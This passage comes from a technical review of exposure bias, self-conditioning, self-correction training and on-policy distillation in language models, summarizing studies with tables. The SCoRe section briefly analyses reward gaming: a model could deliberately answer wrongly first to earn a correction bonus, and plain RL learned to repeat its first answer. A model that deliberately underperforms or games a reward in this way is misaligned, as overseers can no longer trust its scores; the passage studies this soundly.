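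Huszár also suspected that the bad samples came from the training objective combined with a model too weak to fit the data. Ordinary training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which penalizes a model only lightly for producing some text that no person would write. If he was right, a stronger model would write fewer bad samples even if it never trained on its own text.

### Rewarding the finished text

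Ranzato and colleagues replaced the fixed target with a reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole text, and a program computes the reward by comparing it with the human version using BLEU or ROUGE, which both count shared word sequences. A randomly initialized model has thousands of words to choose from at every step, so it almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts from a model trained by imitation. At first it applies reinforcement learning only to the last two or three words of each text, then extends it in stages to the whole text.

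| Task and score | Imitation | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER won on all three tasks, but it changes two things at once. The model trains on its own text, and it trains to raise the same score that the test uses. In summarization, the choice of score clearly mattered. Of two MIXER models that both trained on their own text, the one trained on BLEU reached a BLEU of 9.3, while the one trained on ROUGE reached only 5.8, below the 8.2 of plain imitation. Translation is better evidence that training on the model's own words helps, because scheduled sampling gained 2.4 points there without any reward, compared with MIXER's 3.0.

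### How much does the mismatch cost?

By 2019, researchers had proposed many fixes for exposure bias but had rarely measured it. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured it by training a transformer on Wikipedia articles and comparing its continuations of real passages with its continuations of passages it had written itself. Both kinds of passage followed the same 20-word opening and were 20 to 60 words long, and the model then added another 20 words. If errors accumulate, the continuations of the model's own passages should be worse, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

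The gap between continuations of real text and continuations of the model's own text was tiny and did not widen. Automatic scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1 percent or less. Human raters scored continuations of 60-word passages from 0 to 5. Quality was rated 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own. Consistency with the earlier text was rated 3.93 and 3.80, but the model-written passages that raters compared against were themselves worse than the real ones.

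He and colleagues also wanted to compare the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so they used a large transformer as the source of the "true" text and trained a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model's predictions were 1 to 3 percent further from the truth after its own text than after text from the source. After source text with the words shuffled, they were almost 90 percent further off, but the effect of the shuffling shrank as the model wrote more.

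As He and colleagues acknowledge, a model that ignores all earlier text would pass these tests perfectly. Huszár had found the same degenerate solution for scheduled sampling. He and colleagues also anticipate Foster and colleagues' argument that ordinary training already fits the distribution over whole sequences, even though every prefix comes from people.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using the theory behind DAgger. They took a small GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and used another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the expert. Let ε be the average KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions on the expert's text, and R(l) the sum of those divergences over l tokens of the model's own text. If errors do not accumulate, R(l) is lε. The T²ε bound from the analysis of driving allows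 it to be as large as l²ε. Their measure of accumulation is the excess over the lower value:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{R(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon}$$

The model completed 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a total of 512 tokens each. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so the total error grew almost quadratically. The excess also depended heavily on the method used to choose each token from the model's probabilities.

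| Choice of each token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from flatter probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text had a repetition score of 0.03. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, it could repeat a sentence about a naval blockade over and over. Arora and colleagues suggest that randomness in choosing tokens gets the model out of such loops before the text drifts too far from anything in its training data.

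They explain convincingly why developers could miss the problem. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, tests how well the model predicts each word of a human text, so the earlier words are always correct. It can measure ε but not what happens after the model's own mistakes. In their data, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token on the expert's text, but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text.

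Errors accumulated less than "near-quadratic" suggests. An excess of 61 percent means that the total error was about 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation, whereas the bound allows up to 512 times for a text of 512 tokens.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both compare errors after the model's own text with errors after reference text. He and colleagues mostly looked at passages of 20 to 60 words with plain sampling, while Arora and colleagues looked at up to 512 tokens with several decoding methods. If the excess error grows in proportion to length, 39 percent at 512 tokens corresponds to about 5 percent at 60, which is not far from the 1 to 3 percent in the earlier study. Arora and colleagues also used KL divergence, which can grow without limit when one model gives a token almost no probability. The distances that He and colleagues used have a maximum,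 so a few very bad predictions affect them less.

The stand-in expert is a weakness of the later study, because a fine-tuned GPT-2 has also rarely seen a sentence repeated twenty times and so poorly predicts what a person would write next inside such a loop. The repetition scores do not depend on the expert, though, and they support the same conclusion. Small models of that period did get worse in long texts, and much of the damage came from always picking the most probable token, which developers can change without any training.

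### A running sum with planted errors

It is hard to say what counts as an error in open-ended text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where each reply is clearly right or wrong. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model has to reply with the running total of the numbers so far, without writing out any reasoning. If the user names "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in turn, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

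The scoring counts only new mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly answers 67 after "coach" and then answers 3 after "doubt", the second turn counts as correct because the addition is right, even though the total is wrong. A drop in accuracy per turn therefore can't simply reflect an old mistake carried forward in the total.

It helps to know what to expect if a model's errors do not affect each other. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, the chance of H steps without an error is p^H. This chance falls to one half at

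$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693. Because a gain of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, Sinha and colleagues think scores on short tasks understate progress.

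The models Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025 fell far short of this baseline. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn would produce that result, but the models' first steps were more accurate than that, and turn-by-turn measurements confirmed that accuracy fell during the run. The same models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did only one of these tasks and didn't have to keep a running total.

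The length of the conversation alone might cause the decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because the conversations were all the same length, any difference in accuracy comes from the errors in the earlier replies.

With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong replies in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier replies contain mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call the self-conditioning effect.

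Larger models handled long histories better. With thinking off, three of the largest open models of 2025, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they got steadily worse as the share of errors in the history rose. In these tests, larger models were affected more than smaller ones by their own apparent mistakes.

This would make more sense if the models use errors as evidence of what kind of text they are continuing. Unfamiliar text alone is a weaker explanation, because larger models have seen more kinds of text and generally handle unusual input better. Suppose half of the calculations in a training corpus come from careful writers, who get 1 percent of lines wrong, and half from careless writers, who get 20 percent wrong. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will assign a probability of 10.5 percent to an error in the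 first line. After ten correct lines, the probability of an error in the next line falls to 3 percent. If the first line is wrong, the probability for the second rises to 19 percent. A better predictor makes these adjustments more reliably. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation when they relate self-conditioning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input.

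If this is right, self-conditioning can occur without any mismatch between training and use. Training that targets or rewards a right answer even after a series of wrong ones would help. Imitating more text, or imitating it more accurately, would not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues planted the wrong replies in this experiment, however. That gave them good control over the error rate but leaves open whether a model's own mistakes, which may cluster in particular kinds of sums, have the same effect. The researchers also reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. Those figures are suggestive at best, because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may be following its own earlier errors or may just be facing a task it can't do.

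### Why thinking models escaped

When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, so that they wrote out reasoning before each reply, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. These models had gone through reinforcement learning on their own outputs, but the result doesn't establish that on-policy training cures exposure bias.

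Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the cause may be that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the model works out each new turn independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier replies.

Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Their other results show that the same Qwen3 models do self-condition with thinking off, so the weight changes from reinforcement learning are not enough to prevent self-conditioning without the written reasoning. Training could still be the explanation, because it may have mainly affected the thinking mode.

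Sinha and colleagues also got a Gemma3 model to keep a running sum correctly for more turns, without any new training, by showing it only the most recent turns. This removed some of the model's errors but also made the context shorter, so either change could explain the improvement. Dropping older turns also suits this task, because the model needs only the latest total.

Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned when their history contained flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the conversation because the models stopped reasoning when it was missing. The Gemma3 test therefore differs from the Qwen3 test both in how the models were trained and in what their conversation history included.

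The Qwen3 result shows that thinking models can avoid self-conditioning, but it gives little evidence about whether on-policy data is the reason. To find out more, someone could train one copy of a model by SFT on written reasoning and another by reinforcement learning, then test both with the earlier reasoning kept and with it removed. Even if the reinforcement learning copy clearly did better, that would not show that the model's own samples were the cause.

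Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up about 2,180 numbers in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six when they had to answer directly. These models are all old now, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

### An error that persists without spreading

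Serval's follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026), shows that a mistake can do lasting damage without causing new mistakes. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. Its replies stayed in the conversation. Without intervention, it never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps.

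In one of the model's replies from step 100 onward, Serval then changed the count to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

After the planted error, the model still added one each time, so the scoring rule that Sinha and colleagues used would count those later steps as correct. The error persisted because the model continued from the last count, which is more or less what the task required. In DAgger's terms, the error was easy to recover from, since a correct number from outside fixed the count almost at once, but the model did not fix it on its own.

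Text without any errors could also make the count go wrong. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In a later 200-step test with such blocks, it went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when each message also contained the true count. Neutral text of the same length as this reminder did not help.

The model did get worse at recognizing repeated codes over the run, with its error rate rising from about 0.2 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. Serval checked whether earlier mistakes caused this by counting only steps with an error-free history. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These error counts are very small, and the later steps included codes the model had to remember for longer, but the result suggests that a model can get worse late in a task even when it has made no earlier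 errors. These findings come from one small model and one artificial task, and the trivial count stayed accurate while the running sum of Sinha and colleagues did not.

### Training a model to correct itself

If a model tends to continue from its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to show it examples of mistakes followed by corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The model answers a problem, then is told that there might be an error in its solution and asked to fix it if so. It gets the same message whether or not its answer was right.

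"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" compares two ways of doing SFT on recorded corrections, both using data generated by the starting model. STaR keeps two-attempt conversations in which a wrong first answer became right. Pair-SFT combines a wrong and a right answer to the same problem, as if the second corrected the first. The paper also tests adding examples in which both answers are right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. SCoRe is the paper's own method. The figures are percentages of 500 test problems.

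| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Without training, asking the model to look for errors made its answers worse overall. The best result from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was a gain of 1.8 points from the first answer to the second. In one case, the model learned never to change whether an answer was correct.

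Kumar and colleagues traced part of the failure to a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the model's own mistakes. Throughout training, they tested the Pair-SFT model on first answers from the starting model and on its own first answers. It got better at correcting the starting model's answers, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own. The training data came from an earlier version of the same model, and even that difference affected the results.

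A programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro shows the same split. Before training, the model repaired 47.3 percent of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model. Pair-SFT raised this to 59.8 percent and SCoRe to 60.6 percent, so the two methods were practically equal at fixing another model's errors. When the models had to improve their own programs, Pair-SFT's score fell 1.8 points between the first and second attempts, while SCoRe's rose 12.2. This is stronger evidence for exposure bias than anything from the earlier dispute, because it tests the same skill on another model's mistakes and on the model's own.

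Training on fresh samples alone did not solve the problem, however. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as finding and fixing errors and is easier to learn.

SCoRe discourages that shortcut in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the starting model. The model can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to change bad ones. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, r₁ and r₂, each 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). With α = 2, the total is 3 for changing a wrong answer to a right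 one, 2 for two right answers, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model could therefore get the highest reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. The results show no sign of this, since SCoRe's first answers were also better than the starting model's.

In mathematics, the model lost 11.2 points between its first and second answers before SCoRe training and gained 4.4 points after it. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. However, the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix, and it corrected 14.5 percent of them, up from about 9.5 percent before training. The ability to fix errors improved much more in programming, where the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent.

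Both stages seem to matter. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 2.2 points from the first answer to the second without the first stage, and by 2.6 points without the bonus, though differences of about two points are uncertain with only 500 problems. Replacing reinforcement learning in the second stage with STaR had a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of the second answer from 64.4 to 58.4 percent. STaR also trains on text the model wrote, but it doesn't penalize failed corrections and it renews its data at a different rate, so the six-point drop doesn't isolate the value of the model's own samples.

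Recovery doesn't always require reinforcement learning either. Lauffer and colleagues trained agents to recover by imitating an expert that took over after the agent had made mistakes. In both studies, the mistakes came from the model being trained, or a recent version of it, and the training signal favored a real recovery.

In 2025 Sinha and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by prompting models to check their previous total in every turn of the running sum. Gemma3 models were more accurate in the early turns, but the checks used up their context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and some of their checks contained new arithmetic errors.

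## On-policy distillation: a teacher that grades the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student writes, whereas SCoRe gives one reward for each attempt at a problem. Comparing on-policy distillation with SFT on the same teacher's solutions nearly isolates the effect of training on the student's own text instead of the teacher's.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that developers who run SFT on a teacher's solutions normally keep only the correct ones, whereas scoring the student's text passes on all the teacher's habits, good and bad.

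### One wrong solution, token by token

Thinking Machines Lab uses a simple version of the algorithm:

1. The student answers a question by sampling, as it would in ordinary use.
2. The teacher processes the question and the answer in a single pass. It writes nothing, but its output gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote.
3. A program subtracts the student's log probability for each token from the teacher's. The result is the token's score.
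4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The updates lower the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. The method is a version of DAgger for language models that uses the teacher's probabilities in place of the expert's actions.

Suppose the student again writes 3 × 12 = 32 in the pencil problem and ends with 11. With invented probabilities, the scores could look like this:

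| What the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, after "3 × 12 =" | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.70 |
| 32 − 10, instead of a correction | 0.99 | 0.40 | −0.91 |
| 22, after "32 − 10 =" | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 11, after "22 ÷ 2 =" | 0.96 | 0.98 | +0.02 |

The penalty on 32 is large, but SFT on the teacher's solution would also have made 32 less likely. On-policy distillation also penalizes the student for carrying on with 32 − 10, where the teacher would have gone back to fix the error 60 percent of the time. SFT could not provide this second penalty, because a correct solution without that slip doesn't include this situation. If the trainer uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens, not only the ones the student wrote, the student also learns what the correction should look like.

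The subtraction and the division score close to zero because they are right given the line before, whereas RLVR would have penalized them too.

Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example in which the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

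### Generalized knowledge distillation

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the general form of the method in 2023. Their loss mixes fixed texts with texts from the student:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{fixed data}}\big[D(y|x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\big[D(y|x)\big]$$

D(y|x) is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of y. It can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between. With λ = 0 this is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and with λ = 1 all the text comes from the student.

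The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 to 800 million. Training on student text improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. For summarization and arithmetic, Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL, as ordinary distillation does, so the main difference there was whose text the students trained on. A small student trained on 5 percent of the news articles, without the human summaries, beat ordinary distillation on the full dataset with summaries.

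All these students had already gone through SFT. Agarwal and colleagues assume the student can write text good enough for a teacher's feedback to be useful.

Other experiments found smaller gains or none. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two approaches on grade-school mathematics and programming. Training on the student's own text raised accuracy in mathematics from 33.4 to 35.1 percent, but lowered the share of programs that worked at the first attempt from 26.8 to 22.9 percent.

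### Cheaper than reinforcement learning

The method became popular after *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from its teachers' outputs, and used only mathematics and programming questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

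| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time. But both methods train on the student's own text, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on that text helps. Distillation had a far stronger model to learn from and feedback on every token.

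Yang and colleagues also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent after distillation, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain was one problem, the same as on AIME 2025.

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with public tools and added a comparison with SFT. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60 percent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent. On that estimate, distillation used one-ninth as much computation as SFT if the SFT examples already exist, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher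 still has to write them.

However, the SFT figure is extrapolated from a trend, and the two methods used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT examples, and Qwen3-8B scored the student's text in on-policy distillation. Qwen3-8B worked slightly better than the planned Qwen3-32B, but the compute estimate assumes the larger model.

### Students too far from their teacher

In 2026 researchers began to study why distillation sometimes fails even with a strong teacher. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, analyzed what one update does to the probability p of the token the student wrote. If A is the token's score, the change in probability is roughly proportional to

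$$|A|\;p\,(1-p)^2$$

A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore moves about a hundred times less than one with a probability of 0.3 and the same score. The rarer token is also scored only once in a thousand tries. If the student almost never uses the teacher's preferred token, the updates make what the student does write less likely without teaching it what to write instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with one teacher and two students. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model made by training the first student with reinforcement learning, so the two produced similar text. The first student moved closer to the teacher on held-out text in most situations. The second student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, gave little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens and in some situations moved further away.

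A mismatch in a single token can do a lot of damage. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended answers with a marker to which the teacher gave almost no probability, so the marker scored −22.5. In one batch, this position accounted for 32 percent of the influence that 200 sampled positions had on each other's updates. With further training, the student stopped ending its answers and began to repeat itself. Because repetitive text is easy to predict, the teacher's probabilities then agreed well with the student's, and the falling divergence hid the failure.

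SFT on the teacher's text before distillation reduces this problem by making the student more likely to produce the teacher's tokens. Zhang and colleagues also switched to forward KL wherever the student gave the teacher's preferred tokens too little probability. This raised average math accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

A strong teacher that writes like the student isn't always enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the teacher must also have abilities that the student's training hasn't already covered, and that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it does.

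### Late in a long answer

The case for using the student's own text is strongest late in an answer, where the student has had the most time to drift from what the teacher would write. But at that point the teacher is continuing text unlike its own, which is the same problem the student had under SFT.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared training on different parts of the student's answers, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Training on the first 30 percent of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30 percent taught the student almost nothing. In a separate test, the teacher finished answers that the student had begun. The more the student had already written, the closer the teacher's accuracy fell to the student's, so late in an answer the teacher is often scoring text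 that it could not have continued to a correct result itself.

Two other papers support training on the beginning of each answer. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found the largest differences between teacher and student in the early tokens, possibly because small models are worse at planning a solution than at carrying one out. The method in *O²PD* (2026) trains only on the first 20 percent of each answer.

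Giving later tokens less weight mainly speeds up training. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 49.3 percent on AIME 2025 after ten steps with this weighting, compared with 42.4 percent without it. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 49.7 versus 48.0 percent.

### A teacher that has seen a solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the student and the teacher start as the same model, so the method doesn't need a larger model. Unlike the student's prompt, the teacher's also contains a worked solution to the problem. The usual explanation for the student's improvement is that the teacher's scores pass on information from that solution.

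Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by replacing the solution with a solution to a different problem. They told the teacher in the prompt that the example was not a hint. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three competitions.

| Extra information in the teacher's prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
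|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Final answer only | 18.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Solution to a different problem | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |

For Qwen3-8B the difference was larger. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.5 to 45.0 percent when the teacher was given the right solution, and to 55.8 percent when it was given an unrelated one, so the improvement clearly did not depend on giving the teacher the answer. Worked physics problems, however, lowered accuracy and led to endless repetition, so a mathematical example probably changes how the teacher writes in a way that is useful to copy.

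The collapse without extra information is odd, because a teacher with the same weights and information as the student should have nothing to teach it, and training should leave the student roughly unchanged. The training procedure itself may do damage that a good example in the prompt has to outweigh.

### Does the student need a teacher at all?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, went further and removed the teacher. They first checked teachers' scores for the final-result tokens in a correct and an incorrect answer by Qwen3-1.7B to each of 500 questions. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative for a correct result or positive for an incorrect one. By this measure, 30.6 percent of the scores from a 4-billion-parameter teacher were wrong, as were 50.6 percent of those from a 235-billion-parameter teacher, which gave negative scores to almost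 every result, correct or not. Yet students that trained only on answers with wrong scores improved as much as the others.

Ding and Zhang's measure is too strict about scores for incorrect results. In the pencil example, 11 gets a slightly positive score because it follows correctly from 22, and the method penalizes the earlier mistake instead. Their measure would count that score as wrong, although the method should produce it. Negative scores for correct results are harder to justify.

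Their next experiment is more convincing. They trained only on the 20 percent of tokens to which the student gave the lowest probability, and replaced the teacher's scores with a constant −0.5. The student improved about as much as with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. With a constant of +0.2, training collapsed. They then made the penalty larger wherever the student's probabilities were more spread out. This version, which used no teacher, reward or correct answers, raised the AIME 2024 score by 35.4 points, to about 49 percent, and beat distillation by 16.8 points.

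The choice of student may explain much of this. Ding and Zhang started with Qwen3's reasoning mode off. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen3-1.7B scores 13.4 percent on AIME 2024 with reasoning off and 48.3 percent with it on. The teacherless method therefore brought the model to about the level it already reached with reasoning on, and under a constant penalty the student's answers grew to about 12,000 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B had learned to reason through distillation from larger Qwen3 models, so suppressing unlikely tokens may have restored an ability it first got from a teacher. Ichihara and colleagues also used Qwen3 students with reasoning off, so this could explain part of their results too.

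Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether a teacher's guidance points toward correct answers. They had the student finish its answer repeatedly from many points in the text to find which next tokens led to success. They then measured the similarity between the update that would most improve the chance of success and the update the teacher would cause. A similarity of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

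| Student and test | Similarity in correct answers | Similarity in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, reading comprehension | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7B, reading comprehension | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6B, general knowledge | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7B, general knowledge | 0.012 | 0.028 |

Guidance was better where the student was going wrong, as expected from the argument for on-policy training, although the last of these differences could be due to chance. But all the similarities are tiny. Many disagreements between teacher and student are about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", and the student is trained on those too.

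### Own text, dense feedback or reverse KL?

Thinking Machines Lab tested the value of giving feedback on every token. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. Distillation reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, though the student ended up only about as good as its teacher. In both runs the model trained on its own text and ended up much the same, so the difference in speed comes from the feedback, though reinforcement learning also had to discover a good way of solving the problems, which distillation only had to copy.

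For final accuracy, the best evidence comes from Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. They varied whose text the student trained on and the direction of the KL divergence separately. In all four combinations the teacher supplied its full probabilities at every token, so the density of the feedback stayed the same. The student was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which had no earlier post-training to bring back, and the teachers were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These are average accuracies over both teachers and four mathematics benchmarks, for training on texts of up to 128 or 4,096 tokens:

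| Whose text | KL direction | 128 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Forward | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| Teacher's | Reverse | 32.8 | 33.4 |
| Student's | Forward | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| Student's | Reverse | 34.5 | 36.5 |

With long texts, switching from the teacher's text and forward KL to the student's text and reverse KL gained 4.8 points. The student's text accounts for 3.1 to 4.0 of those points, depending on which change is made first, and reverse KL accounts for the rest. With short texts of 128 tokens, where the student has little room to go wrong, most of the gain came from reverse KL, and switching to the student's text while keeping forward KL lowered the score.

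This fits the finding that the beginning of an answer matters most. Thirty percent of a 4,096-token text is still more than 1,200 tokens, long enough for the student to make mistakes but perhaps early enough for the teacher's feedback to help.

In long training on the student's text, reverse KL pushed the average answer to about 8,190 tokens. The limit was 8,192, which means the models hardly ever stopped by themselves. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by starting with short texts and lengthening them only while the student's probabilities stayed spread out enough. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised average accuracy from 36.4 to 40.0 percent and cut the average answer to 2,688 tokens. The accuracy gain is about as large as the one from using the student's text.

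The best model after distillation was not the best one to train further. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the student that had trained on its own text with reverse KL fell from about 45 to 36 percent on one benchmark, while the one trained with forward KL rose from about 40 to 45 percent. Reverse KL had left the first student nearly certain of each next token, so its rollouts varied little and gave reinforcement learning few alternatives to select from.

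All these comparisons give each method the same number of training steps. Each step takes more computation with student text, because the student has to write new answers and the teacher has to score them, while a teacher's texts and probabilities can be stored and reused. In the one setting where Zhao and colleagues compared the methods by amount of computation, with 128-token texts and reverse KL, training on the teacher's text reached the same accuracy with substantially less computation.

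## Preference optimization with fixed and with fresh samples

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score whatever the student writes. Developers who want a model to write answers that people like usually have only a fixed set of answer pairs that people have compared. Offline methods, such as DPO in its original form, train the model directly on these pairs. Online methods use the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which then ranks new answers from the first.

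Online training outperforms offline training in most comparisons of the two, even though both start from the same human judgments. The judge that scores the model's new answers learned what people prefer only from those judgments, and the new answers add no information about it. Offline training skips the judge, where information can get lost, so on this reasoning it should do at least as well.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two routes end at the same model if the judge and the model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution at every stage. At least one of these assumptions must fail in practice.

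### What a pair leaves out

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C. People preferred A to B, and nobody has rated C. The table shows two models that DPO could produce from this single comparison, with β = 1.

| | Preferred answer A | Rejected answer B | Unlisted answer C | DPO loss | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
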